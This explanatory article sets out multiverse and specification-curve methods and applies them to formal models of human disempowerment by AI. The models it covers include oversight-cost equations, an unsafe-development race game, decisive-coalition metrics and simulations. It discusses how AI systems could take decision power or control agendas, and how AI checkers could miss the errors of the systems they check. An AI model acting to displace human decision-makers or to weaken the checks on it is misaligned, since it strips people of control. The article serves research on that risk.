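# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis of formal models of human disempowerment

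## How multiverse and specification-curve analysis work

Multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis are statistical methods for finding out how much a research result depends on choices the researcher could reasonably have made differently. In both, researchers run the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results instead of one. Psychologists and statisticians developed the methods in the mid-2010s for analyzing data, but the idea doesn't require data, and researchers can also apply it to formal models of human disempowerment. These models use equations or computer code to describe how people hand decisions to AI systems, and whether the process ends in a lasting loss of humans' effective influence over collective outcomes. A modeler has to decide how hard firms compete, how much it costs to have a person check a machine's decision, and how institutions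 react. Another modeler could defend different settings and reach a different outcome.

### Forking paths

Researchers make many small decisions when they turn raw data into a published number. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, gives a simple example. A team can measure its main variable in three ways, clean the data in two, set up the statistical model in three and estimate it by either of two techniques. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible analyses of one question on one data set, and an ordinary paper reports one of them. Researchers usually call this latitude *researcher degrees of freedom*, a phrase that goes back to a 2011 paper by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn.

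Choosing an analysis in light of the data can make a p-value misleading, even if the researcher runs only one of the 36. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths", after a Borges story. The choice may be sensible, but different data would have made a different analysis look sensible, and that one might have produced a finding too. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and its calculation assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. When that assumption is false, false positives occur more often than the stated rate, even if the researcher acted honestly.

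In *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, the opening chapter of a 2025 book, Young and Cumberworth describe a problem of unequal information. Analysts who have the data know how fragile a result is, while readers see only the estimates the analysts picked. The chapter also draws on studies in which many teams analysed the same data independently. No two teams used the same model, and when the organisers asked participants to predict the spread of results, nearly all guessed too narrow a range.

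### Running the whole multiverse

Sara Steegen and three colleagues named multiverse analysis in their 2016 paper *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They tested it on a 2013 psychology paper, which reported that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single or in a relationship. Steegen's group found five points in the data preparation where the original team could have chosen differently, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" counts as single. For the first of the paper's two experiments, these options gave 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent, for example because they excluded women by the cycle length they reported but dated their cycles by a different, computed length. The original paper had reported a statistically significant result (p = .012), but seven of the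 remaining 120 combinations gave one (p below .05).

The following terms also apply to formal models. A *modelling choice* is a point at which the author must pick one of several options. A *specification* is one complete analysis or model, with one option selected for each modelling choice. The *multiverse* is the set of all specifications, excluding incoherent combinations of options. An option belongs in it only if it is *defensible*, meaning that an informed researcher could justify it from theory or evidence. Short and colleagues propose testing this by asking whether the analysis could survive peer review if it were the only one in the paper. They apply the test to whole specifications as well as single options, because two options that are sound separately can be unsound together. Researchers still disagree about which options pass.

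Steegen's group took its options, where it could, from earlier papers by the same psychologists, so the 120 specifications approximate what they might have done, which is a narrower set than all the good ways to study the question. In *What’s a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman look back on the 2016 paper, which Gelman co-wrote, and describe the method as mostly a tool for reflection and critique. They are warier of using it to settle what is true.

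### The hurricane names

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson turned the same idea into a three-step procedure in *Specification Curve*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2020: choose the specifications, plot the results, and test them jointly. Their main example is a 2014 study in which Kiju Jung and colleagues reported that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find those names less threatening and take fewer precautions. Within months, four published critiques each proposed a different analysis under which the effect disappeared.

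**Choosing the specifications.** Each specification in the set must be consistent with the theory, expected to be statistically valid, and not redundant. Near-copies, such as one specification that uses the logarithm of x + 1 and another that uses x + 1.1, would inflate the count without adding information. The table lists the choices in the hurricane study, with the number of options that Krähmer and Young (2026), in *Visualizing vastness*, give for each.

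| Modelling choice | What Jung and colleagues did | Alternatives | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms with extreme death tolls | Dropped Katrina and Audrey | Drop Katrina only, or neither | 3 |
| Storms with extreme damages | Kept the rest | Drop the one, two or three costliest | 4 |
| Femininity of the name | Rating from 1 to 11 | Male or female | 2 |
| Type of regression | Negative binomial, a model for counts | Ordinary least squares on the logarithm of deaths | 2 |
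| Scale for damages | Dollars | Logarithm of dollars | 2 |
| Where the effect should appear | In interaction with damages and air pressure | Five others, including a plain effect on deaths | 6 |
| Control variables | None | Year, or a marker for storms after 1979 | 3 |

The product is 1,728. The supplement to Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson's *Specification curve analysis* (2020) gives the reasoning behind each row. In the sixth row, for example, both options are defensible. Jung and colleagues tested whether a feminine name matters more in more destructive storms, which is reasonable because failing to prepare for a harmless storm causes no deaths. But their stated hypothesis was only that feminine names lead to more deaths, and about 90% of the storms killed at least one person, so it is also reasonable to test for an effect regardless of how destructive the storm was.

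The size of the multiverse also involves some judgement. The supplement lists only six rules for excluding storms, because it drops high-damage storms only after dropping the two deadliest. Combined with the other analytic choices, these rules give 864 specifications. Crossing every rule about deaths with every rule about damages, as Krähmer and Young do, gives 1,728. Simonsohn and colleagues also left out a variation they called sensible, widening the sample to tropical storms and to hurricanes elsewhere in the world.

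A specification curve has two panels. In the upper panel, each dot is the result of one specification, here the number of extra deaths attributed to a feminine name, and the dots are ordered from the smallest result on the left to the largest on the right. The lower panel is a grid with a row for every option, and the marks beneath each dot show which options produced that result. An option makes little difference if its marks are spread evenly across the row, but it lowers the result if they bunch on the left and raises it if they bunch on the right.

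Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications of the hurricane study, and the estimates ranged from about one fewer death to twelve more. The estimate was positive, the direction Jung and colleagues had claimed, in 1,704 specifications, but only 37 of those were statistically significant. Krähmer and Young replotted the results and found the original estimate near the top of the range. The treatment of extreme storms and the type of regression changed the estimate most. Rating femininity on a scale instead of recording only male or female made little difference.

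Krähmer and Young estimate that the grid below a specification curve becomes hard to read once it holds more than 200 or 300 specifications. The original hurricane figure therefore showed only the 50 highest results, the 50 lowest and a random 200 from in between. This keeps the extremes visible, but it leaves out 88% of the results in between and makes unusual results look common. Krähmer and Young propose replacing the row of dots with a smooth distribution and shading the grid by how often each option occurs at each level of the result.

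A curve that lies mostly above zero does not show that the true effect is probably above zero. The specifications need not be equally likely to be right, and many are closely related, so similar results may reflect little more than how many variants of one approach the researcher listed. Rohrer and colleagues use an existing name for this misreading, the "illusion of probability".

**Joint testing.** The third step deals with part of that problem. All 1,728 estimates come from the same storms, so they are correlated and don't count as 1,728 separate pieces of evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the storms' names at random, leaving each storm's deaths, damages and date unchanged, so that any link between names and deaths was due to chance. They did this 500 times, running all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset, to see what the whole curve looks like when names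 have no effect on deaths.

The real curve looked much like the shuffled ones. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, so the joint p-value in the 2015 paper is 425/500, or .85. The median estimate (1.63 extra deaths) and the share of estimates with the same sign were also unremarkable, with p-values of .459 and .156. The method assumes that any storm could have received any name, which is not quite true because naming practice changed in 1979. This is one reason year is among the possible controls.

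A second example in the same paper had the opposite result. In a well-known field experiment, employers had called back fictitious applicants less often when the name on the résumé was distinctively Black. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 90 specifications, all of which showed an effect in the same direction, and 85 were significant. Fewer than one shuffled data set in 500 produced as many significant results. The agreement on direction was much weaker evidence than it looks, with a p-value of .125. Since Simonsohn and colleagues count exact ties at half weight, about a quarter of the shuffled data sets must also have produced 90 results with the same sign. Specifications that share their data and most of their assumptions will often all give the same sign even when there is no effect.

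The meaning of the joint p-value is open to dispute. Rohrer and colleagues report doubts about whether "no effect in any specification" is a sensible hypothesis to test and whether readers will misinterpret the result. Still, the shuffling gives the researcher an outside standard for judging how impressive 37 out of 1,728 is.

### Formal models

A formal model is a set of assumptions written in mathematics or code, from which the modeller works out the consequences. Some models consist of equations, such as one that gives the rate at which firms delegate decisions to AI systems as a function of how many firms have already done so. Others are game-theoretic. The modeller lists the players, their possible moves and the payoffs, and looks for an equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In an agent-based simulation, the modeller writes rules of behaviour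 for many simulated people or firms, lets them interact over many rounds, and records the patterns that develop.

All of these contain parameters, which are numbers that the modeller can turn up or down. They also contain *structural choices*, which concern the mechanism or the shape of a relationship. An invented example shows the difference. Let $x$ be the share of a firm's decisions that it has delegated to AI, from 0 to 1, and let $c(x)$ be the oversight cost, here the price of having a person check one of those decisions. The firm pays for checks as long as they cost less than $v$, the value of the mistakes they prevent. One modeller thinks that competent checkers become scarce as delegation spreads, and writes

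$$c(x) = a + bx.$$

Another thinks that checking tools improve with use, and writes

$$c(x) = \frac{a}{1 + bx}.$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $v = 3$ in both models, the cost in the first model reaches 3 when $x = (v - a)/b = 0.5$, so the firm stops checking once it has delegated more than half of its decisions. In the second model, the cost starts at 1 and falls to 0.2, so the firm never stops checking.

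In the first model, raising the parameter $b$ to 8 brings the stopping point forward to a quarter of all decisions, and with any value below 2 the firm never stops checking. In the second model, no positive value of $b$ changes the outcome. A modeller who had started from the second equation could try a thousand values, find human oversight intact in every run, and report that the result is very robust. The result would be robust to $b$, but it depends entirely on the shape of the cost curve, which was the same in all thousand runs.

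The example also shows how a formal model differs from a regression. The hurricane study estimated extra deaths from records of real storms, so its estimate has a margin of error that data on more storms would narrow. The stopping point of 0.5 follows algebraically from the model's assumptions. Observing real firms could show that those assumptions describe no actual firm, but it couldn't change the result they imply. Simulations with random elements resemble experiments in that their results vary from run to run, but the computer generates that variation according to the modeller's instructions, so further runs only give a more exact answer about the model.

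The first two steps of specification-curve analysis carry over to formal models fairly directly. Modellers can list the defensible equations for oversight cost, as analysts list defensible regressions, and sort the outcomes into a curve. The third step does not carry over, because a formal model has no column of data to shuffle for a significance test. Modellers have to replace it with something else, such as the fraction of specifications that end in disempowerment.

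Modellers have at least as much freedom in their choices as statisticians do. A modeller who dislikes an outcome can change an equation and quickly rerun the program, and the paper need not mention it. Yet modellers have been slower to worry about this. Saltelli (2019), in *A short comment on statistical versus mathematical modelling*, observed that statistics was in a public crisis over its methods while "more sedate tones" prevailed among modellers. He attributed this partly to mathematical modelling being spread over many fields, with no professional body that could issue a warning as the American Statistical Association did. Psychologists and medical researchers can register their hypotheses before they see the results, but Saltelli wrote that registering a modelling exercise before writing the code was "unheard of".

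That last remark is one expert's impression from seven years ago. He had firmer evidence, from a systematic review of published work, that most modelling studies either skip sensitivity analysis (the study of how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs) or do it badly. He suspects one reason is that a proper analysis may give a range of outputs too wide to be useful to whoever commissioned the model, so analysts are tempted to understate the uncertainty in the inputs until the range looks acceptable.

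Saltelli divides a model's error into two parts. One comes from a model too simple for its subject, and it shrinks as the modeller adds detail. The other comes from uncertain inputs, and it grows with detail because each new input adds its own uncertainty. A sweep over parameter values, like the thousand values of $b$ above, measures only the error from uncertain inputs, so the modeller has to change the equations to learn anything about the error from oversimplification.

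## Formal models of human disempowerment and the choices built into them

Each formal model of disempowerment covers part of a larger argument that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes without equations. In this account, people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. (About 60% of US economic output pays for labour.) If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep strict human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money to shape policy and opinion. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse, and eventually people may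 be unable to command resources or affect outcomes at all.

To run this argument on a computer, a modeller first has to choose an equation or rule for each part of it and a measurable quantity to represent influence. The modellers below made these choices differently, and several of their results depend on a single choice.

### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, focus mainly on what to measure. Their model, written for the policy research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants, and *minimal* if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions,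 the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. Fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may gain decision-making power of their own, or AI systems may control which options reach the people who decide. To see how the metrics respond, suppose a five-person company board decides by simple majority, so any three members form a minimal decisive coalition.

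| Board | Minimal coalitions | Size of each | Made up only of people | Made up only of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If two people leave and nobody replaces them, the coalitions shrink but remain entirely human. If AI systems take the two empty seats, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same, and only the membership changes. Control of the agenda is harder to detect, because counting seats still gives ten coalitions of three people even when an AI system picks the two proposals that the five people vote on.

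The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Read literally, this describes concentrated power, whether humans or machines hold it. Three generals who rule by agreement would meet the definition, as would a jury of twelve that has to be unanimous, because only all twelve together can settle anything. If a hundred AI systems governed by majority vote and no human had a seat, there would be about 10²⁹ minimal coalitions, and that world would be far from the terminal state. A modeller who counts terminal states will therefore classify some worlds differently from one who checks whether any decisive coalition still contains people.

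The conclusion depends on assuming that disempowerment is irreversible. The mathematics identifies an end state but does not show that people could not return from it. Moon and Boudreaux base that assumption on theories in which people who stop making decisions eventually lack the skills, institutions and political standing to start again. They also recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, so Moon and Boudreaux seem to regard reversibility as something to measure. RAND's summary of the work lists metrics and recommendations, but no comparison of results under different assumptions.

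### What it costs to check a machine

The invented cost curves in the previous section have a more elaborate counterpart in the work of Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They imagine a range of tasks numbered from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. In slightly simplified notation, task $i$ costs

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K}$$

to automate, where $K$ combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. Having a person verify the result costs

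$$c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t_i}{S}.$$

Here $w$ is an expert's wage, $t_i$ is the time it takes to discover a mistake, and $S$ is the stock of human experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because somebody has to be responsible for the outcome in the meantime.

A firm automates a task if the cost of automating it, $c_A$, is below the wage. It can afford a human check if the cost of checking, $c_H$, is below its verification budget, $B$. As computing power grows, automation spreads to every task, but more computing power doesn't make human checks cheaper. The dangerous tasks are those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because a firm may profit from deploying AI on them anyway.

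Experience changes over time according to

$$\dot S = T_m + T_{sim} - dS,$$

where $\dot S$ is the rate of change of $S$, $T_m$ is the time people spend on routine work, $T_{sim}$ is the time they spend practising in simulations, and $d$ is the rate at which experience fades. In the long run $S$ settles at $(T_m + T_{sim})/d$. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer people who can check the machines later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

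They then let $\tau$ stand for alignment, the degree to which AI systems do what people intend, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human effort $T_{nm}$ raises it, and the gap $\Delta m$ between the share of tasks AI can cheaply do and the share people can afford to check lowers it:

$$\dot\tau = (1-\tau)\,T_{nm} - \eta\,\tau\,\Delta m.$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how fast AI systems drift when nobody is checking, and a negative gap counts as zero. The outcome measure is a "leak" of misaligned, unchecked work,

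$$X = (1-\tau)(1-s)L,$$

where $L$ is the amount of AI labour and $s$ is the share of it that people can afford to verify.

The long-run result of this model depends largely on the policy on simulated practice. In an invented example, AI can already do every task cheaply, so routine human work has stopped. The wage and the budget both equal 1, $t_i = i$, $d = 0.5$, $\eta = 1$, and people spend 0.3 of their time on steering and checking. The table gives the long-run result under three policies.

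| Simulated practice | Experience | Tasks people can afford to check | Alignment | AI labour that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.23 | 77% |
| Adjusted by rule, aiming at experience of 0.6 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.30 | 49% |
| Constant, 0.3 of people's time | 0.6 | 60% | 0.43 | 23% |

In the middle row, practice equals $d$ times the shortfall from the target, a rule that Catalini and colleagues propose. This responsive policy does worse than a constant amount of practice because practice drops to zero when experience reaches the target, while experience continues to fade. With no routine work left, practice and fading balance when experience is at half the target. Catalini and colleagues also give the amount of practice that would hold experience at the target, which is $d$ times the target, minus $T_m$, or 0.3 here (the bottom row). A modeller who includes "responsive institutions"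 as an option still has to specify how they respond, and two reasonable-looking formulas give leaks of 49% and 23%.

A firm could also let AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues set the cost of a check to the smaller of the human cost and $\xi/K$, where $\xi$ is the computation a check needs. As computing power grows, $\xi/K$ falls towards zero. They regard the saving as a trap, because an AI checker trained like the system it checks will tend to miss the same mistakes. To represent this, they multiply $\eta$ by a penalty much greater than 1.

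The penalty has an effect only if the alignment equation still uses the gap that human checkers leave. AI checking closes the measured gap entirely, so using that gap multiplies the penalty by zero. With the numbers above, no simulated practice and an invented penalty of 10, the leak is 97% if the modeller enters the human gap and 0% with the measured one. Whether AI-assisted oversight saves or ruins this economy therefore depends on how independent the checker's mistakes are, an empirical question whose answer the model assumes.

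How to model the wage is another choice. In the core model it is constant, so losing experience makes checking more expensive. Later in the paper, Catalini and colleagues consider wages that rise faster than experience, $w = w_0 S^{\zeta}$ with $\zeta > 1$, so checking costs more when experts are more experienced. They use this version to explain why some sectors can't afford experts, not to model skill loss, but putting it into the core model would reverse the missing junior loop. They also note that wages may rise when experts become scarce, which would strengthen the loop.

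Catalini and colleagues disclose many of these choices. They take the wage, the budget and the growth of computing power as given, and say they chose some functional forms for tractability. They compare fixed and adaptive policies in illustrative plots and prove the direction in which each policy lever moves the outcome. Those proofs are better than a parameter sweep because they hold for any parameter values, but they apply only within the chosen equations.

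### Racing with unsafe development

Evolutionary game theorists have studied the competitive part of the argument. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) combines an evolutionary game theory model with an experiment on people. Two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moves a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Each company earns 1 unit of the experiment's currency if both play Safe and 2 if both play Unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, then ends with probability 0.2 after each round, for an average of nine. The leader at the end wins a prize of 100, which the two split if they tie.

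The cost of unsafe play comes at the end, and only a winner or a tied player can pay it. Such a player loses everything with probability

$$q = p_{max} \times \frac{\text{unsafe rounds}}{\text{all rounds}},$$

where $p_{max}$ is the maximum private risk. Fernández Domingos and Han used values of 10%, 60% and 90%.

The model contains four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change. Conditionally Safe opens with Safe and afterwards copies the opponent's last move, and Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe and then does the same. Players in a simulated population compare payoffs and sometimes imitate each other. A player with payoff $f_B$ adopts the strategy of a player with payoff $f_A$ with probability

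$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (f_A - f_B)}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$, the strength of selection, sets how reliably players copy whoever earns more. Players also occasionally switch strategy at random, which is called mutation.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this model and reported how much unsafe play it predicts under strong selection. The last column gives what Fernández Domingos and Han observed among 338 people from the second round onwards.

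| Maximum private risk | Most common strategy in the model | Predicted unsafe play | Unsafe play among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | Conditionally Antisocial Safe | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | Conditionally Safe | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The two conditional strategies differ only in their opening move, so the drop from 98.0% to 1.9% does not necessarily show a population becoming cautious. A population that copies will stay almost entirely unsafe if it opens with Unsafe and almost entirely safe if it opens with Safe.

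Conditionally Safe does well at high risk because only winners can suffer a setback. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, it falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up. It earns 0.6 in that round and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 16.6, and keeps all of it because it never wins. Two Always Unsafe players tie, so each has an expected payoff of $(1 - p_{max})(50 + 18)$, which is 27.2 at a maximum risk of 60% and 6.8 at 90%. Against an Always Unsafe rival, Conditionally Safe therefore does worse than Always Unsafe at 60% but better at 90%.

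The equilibrium depends on the size of the prize as well as the risk. If the prize is $P$ instead of 100 and the maximum risk stays at 60%, each of two Always Unsafe players expects $0.4(P/2 + 18)$. When $P$ is less than 47, this is below 16.6, and a population of Always Unsafe players is no longer in equilibrium because any one of them would gain by switching to Conditionally Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han held the prize and the rest of the competitive structure fixed in all their treatments, which they list as a limitation.

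They also varied the strength of selection and the mutation rate, tried the full range of maximum risk, and removed each of the four strategies in turn. The shift towards conditional safety at high risk held across a wide range of mutation rates when $\beta$ was above 1. As risk increased, the dominant strategy changed at about 20% and again at about 60%. The middle treatment lies just below one of these thresholds, so a slightly higher "medium" risk would have moved the prediction from nearly all unsafe to nearly all safe.

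At 90% risk, people played Unsafe in more than half of all rounds, compared with 1.9% in the strong-selection model, and their behaviour hardly differed between the two higher risk levels. The model matches the human pattern best with $\beta = 0.01$ and a higher mutation rate. With $\beta = 2$, the value in the reference case, a player has a 98% chance of copying a rival who earns just 2 units more. With $\beta = 0.01$, the chance is only 62% even when the rival earns 50 units more. Fernández Domingos and Han chose $\beta = 0.01$ because it fitted their data, so the agreement is not an independent test. It does show that the striking numbers in the table come from assuming that players respond strongly to small differences in earnings.

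The game measures how often companies cut corners, and a setback harms only the company itself, so the game does not yet model disempowerment. To use it in a multiverse of disempowerment models, a modeller would have to add an equation linking unsafe development to people's loss of influence. That equation would involve choices that did not arise in the race papers.

### Simulated societies

Agent-based models could in principle represent the whole argument, including governments and AI systems, but there is little existing work to draw on. *Agency in the Age of AI* (February 2025) reported no known agent-based model of the harms of generative AI. It proposed building models in which three kinds of participant (unaided people, people using AI tools, and autonomous AI agents) interact in settings such as elections and epidemics.

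*Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Astobiza, 2025) simulated cooperators, defectors, super-reciprocators and free riders over 157,097 iterations and tracked 12 core metrics. (The blog post *When artificial agents begin to outperform us* gives 157,000 as the number of agents, not iterations.) Astobiza concludes that the room for human agency shrinks as artificial agents get better at coordinating and optimising. But none of the four types is human. The simulation can show artificial agents cooperating well under pressure, but concluding that this disempowers people requires a separate assumption that the agents' success comes at people's expense. Running more iterations can't test that assumption because it is outside the simulation. The same results would support the opposite conclusion if the modeller assumed that well-coordinated AI systems leave people freer.

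Some modellers now use language models to play the people or firms in a simulation, so they have to choose how to word the prompt, which older models didn't require. Pham and colleagues had language models play the race game and found that the wording of the scenario could change the result even when the rules stayed the same. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, never chose Unsafe at any of the three risk levels when the prompt described a technology race, but it chose Unsafe up to about a third of the time under other stories with identical payoffs. In a separate audit, the same model recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but got expected payoffs right only 16.7% of the time. Modellers who use language models this way should treat the prompt as a modelling choice, just like an equation.

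Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) identify further gaps in their research agenda, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. Earlier models of mixed human and AI populations typically treat artificial agents as independent, although one company may own many of them and make them act together. Han and colleagues also ask how a model should represent laws that change with the technology. They want models in which firms, users and regulators respond to one another, and one of their open questions is which interventions would make such a system safe.

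### The choices side by side

The table lists options that these works use or defend. Some are equations, and others are prose claims that a modeller would have to turn into equations.

| Modelling choice | Option | Who uses or defends it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Winner-takes-all | Fernández Domingos and Han give the full prize to the leader; Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict oversight to become uncompetitive |
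| | Sheltered | Catalini and colleagues argue that liability makes checking worthwhile in fields such as healthcare; Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum human participation in high-stakes fields |
| Oversight cost | Constant | Fernández Domingos and Han charge the same for Safe in every round |
| | Falling with AI help | Catalini and colleagues model AI checkers this way, with a warning about shared mistakes |
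| | Rising as skills fade | Catalini and colleagues, in their core model |
| Institutions | Absent | Fernández Domingos and Han have no regulator in the race |
| | Fixed | Catalini and colleagues, with constant practice and oversight |
| | Responsive | Catalini and colleagues, with policies that adjust; Han and colleagues call for more such models |
| | Eroding | Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-funded states to drift away from citizens |
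| Outcome measure | Share of unsafe choices | Fernández Domingos and Han |
| | Misaligned, unchecked AI output | Catalini and colleagues |
| | Membership of decisive coalitions | Moon and Boudreaux |
| | Economic influence, or ability to meet basic needs | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Time horizon | Nine rounds on average | Fernández Domingos and Han |
| | Long-run steady state | Catalini and colleagues |
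| | Distance from a terminal state | Moon and Boudreaux |

There are two options for competition, three for oversight cost and four for institutions, so these choices alone give 24 combinations. The published models cover only a few of them. The race game, for example, combines winner-takes-all competition with constant oversight costs and no institutions. The literature above does not cover the case where fading skills make safe development more expensive every round while a regulator reduces the prize, although each of those options has a defender.

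The outcome measure can change a model's result even when the rest of the model stays the same. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people remain rich but lose their share of economic influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they can't meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A simulation in which human incomes double while the human share of the economy falls from 60% to 1% shows disempowerment by the relative measure and prosperity by the absolute one. The welfare function in Catalini and colleagues' model also includes a parameter, $\lambda$, that gives the leak no value if AI is only a tool and full value if AI systems are humanity's successors. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 doesn't restore any human influence, but it changes the reported outcome from a catastrophe to an inheritance by AI successors.

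The time horizon deserves more discussion than it gets. In the equation for experience, if routine work and simulated practice both stop, the stock remaining after $t$ years is $e^{-dt}$ times its starting value. If experience fades at 5% a year, 78% of it is left after five years and 8% after fifty. A modeller using this equation could therefore honestly report that human oversight is holding up if the run stops at year five, or that it has gone if the run continues to year fifty.

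A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no published multiverse analysis of these models. It may have missed one, particularly since modellers in other fields often use different names, such as structural sensitivity analysis or multi-model ensembles. The closest work it found is by Fernández Domingos and Han, who removed strategies from their game as well as changing its parameter values, but always kept the same rules of competition. Combining the models would take more than looping over the options in the table, because unsafe moves, leaked labour and decisive coalitions are different quantities. Anyone building the multiverse would first have to decide how much of each amounts to a lasting loss of human influence.

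## The case for running every defensible model and reporting the share

A paper that presents only one model of disempowerment leaves readers to guess what the other defensible models would have shown. For example, someone who saw only one of the two invented cost curves from earlier couldn't tell that the result depended on which curve was used. The most direct remedy is to run every defensible model and publish the *specification share*, the fraction of them that end in disempowerment.

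### What a full count adds

Most modellers already report a few robustness checks, but these usually cover only a small subset of the plausible models, as *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out. Modern computers can run many more. The modeller also chooses which checks to report, so the checks can be cherry-picked just as the main result can. Simonsohn and colleagues argue that it is much harder to cherry-pick a whole family of analyses unnoticed than a single analysis.

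There is some evidence that broad checking works. Muñoz and Young (2018) tested it on simulated data in which they knew which effects were real. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) reports that in their main simulation, which had 50 candidate variables and 100 observations, selecting variables for statistical significance gave a false-positive rate of 11.3%, and screening the results for robustness cut that to 4.4%. These results are for regressions, and nobody has run a comparable test on models of disempowerment.

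Reporting every defensible model also makes disagreements easier to diagnose. Two modellers may reach opposite conclusions because they accept different sets of models, or because they accept the same set but each published a different model from it. If both publish their full sets, readers can tell which. One journal printed four critiques of the hurricane study. Simonsohn and colleagues remark that it could have printed nearly 1,700, along with 37 letters defending the original finding, and that a single specification curve would have been better.

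The same reasoning applies to preregistered plans. A researcher who commits to a single analysis also commits blindly to whatever conclusion it gives. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole set of defensible analyses instead, which shows what the conclusion depends on.

Some defenders of the share go further and treat it as a probability, though reading a share of 9 in 24 as a 38% chance would be the "illusion of probability" again. Low-Choy, Modecki and colleagues, in *Multiverse experiments for enhancing reproducibility and resilience of statistical modelling*, write that a probability can be interpreted as the proportion of universes in which an event occurs, especially for novel events. Disempowerment by AI would be novel, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

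A share of 0 or 100% would be valuable because people who disagree about cost curves or regulators could accept the conclusion without settling their argument. A share in between shows that the agreed assumptions don't determine the outcome, and that anyone who is confident about it is relying on something beyond them. *IPMAN* (2026) reports that scholars tend to prefer asking which specifications matter over counting estimates. The count is still the natural place to start, since it shows whether there is any disagreement between the models to explain.

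### The procedure

The modeller starts by listing the modelling choices, including any that the software makes by default. Short and colleagues describe three ways to find the options: reviewing the literature systematically, consulting experts, or asking independent teams to submit the version each prefers. Because so few models of disempowerment exist, a literature review would probably miss many options, so the other two methods matter more here than in psychology.

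Each option then needs a written reason. Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, grade reasons on five levels, from weakest to strongest: the researcher hasn't noticed there is a choice, common practice in the field, a general rule of thumb, evidence from the data, and a causal theory of the subject. The reasons for a mechanism and for its equation can be at different levels. A modeller may have a good causal theory of why checking gets more expensive as people lose their skills, yet make the increase linear only for convenience.

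Next, the modeller combines the options and drops the incoherent combinations. For example, a model contradicts itself if it combines a law that forbids AI systems to check each other with AI checkers that make oversight easy. Short and colleagues want researchers to list every combination they drop, with the reason, so that readers can look for bias. They also suggest a minimum standard that each specification must meet on its own. In a disempowerment model, people should keep their influence if the AI systems can't do any work. A model that fails this test is faulty, whatever it predicts about capable AI.

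Before running any model, the modeller should fix the outcome rule, which sets what to measure, when to measure it, and where the threshold lies. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) gives a strict example, in which AI agents built multiverses for 324 finance papers and reported how many specifications kept each paper's claim about the direction of an effect. One agent fixed the grid of specifications before any agent estimated an alternative. The agents that rebuilt the data were not allowed to regress the outcome on the treatment, and no agent could read a critique or replication of the paper it was analysing. A small modelling team could do something similar by having one person write the options and the outcome rule and another run the code. The finance agents also began by reproducing each paper's main estimate, which is a sensible way to test the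 code before using it to produce thousands of other results.

### Random seeds and failed runs

A simulation's *random seed* is the number that starts its random-number generator, and the same seed always reproduces the same run. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, treated the seed as one of five choices when they reanalysed a study of friendships in school classrooms, with 40, 400 and 4,000 as its options. Varying the seed shows whether chance affected the result. But nobody has a reason to prefer seed 40 to seed 400, so a seed isn't a modelling choice the way a cost curve is. It makes more sense to run every specification of a simulation under many seeds and keep all the results.

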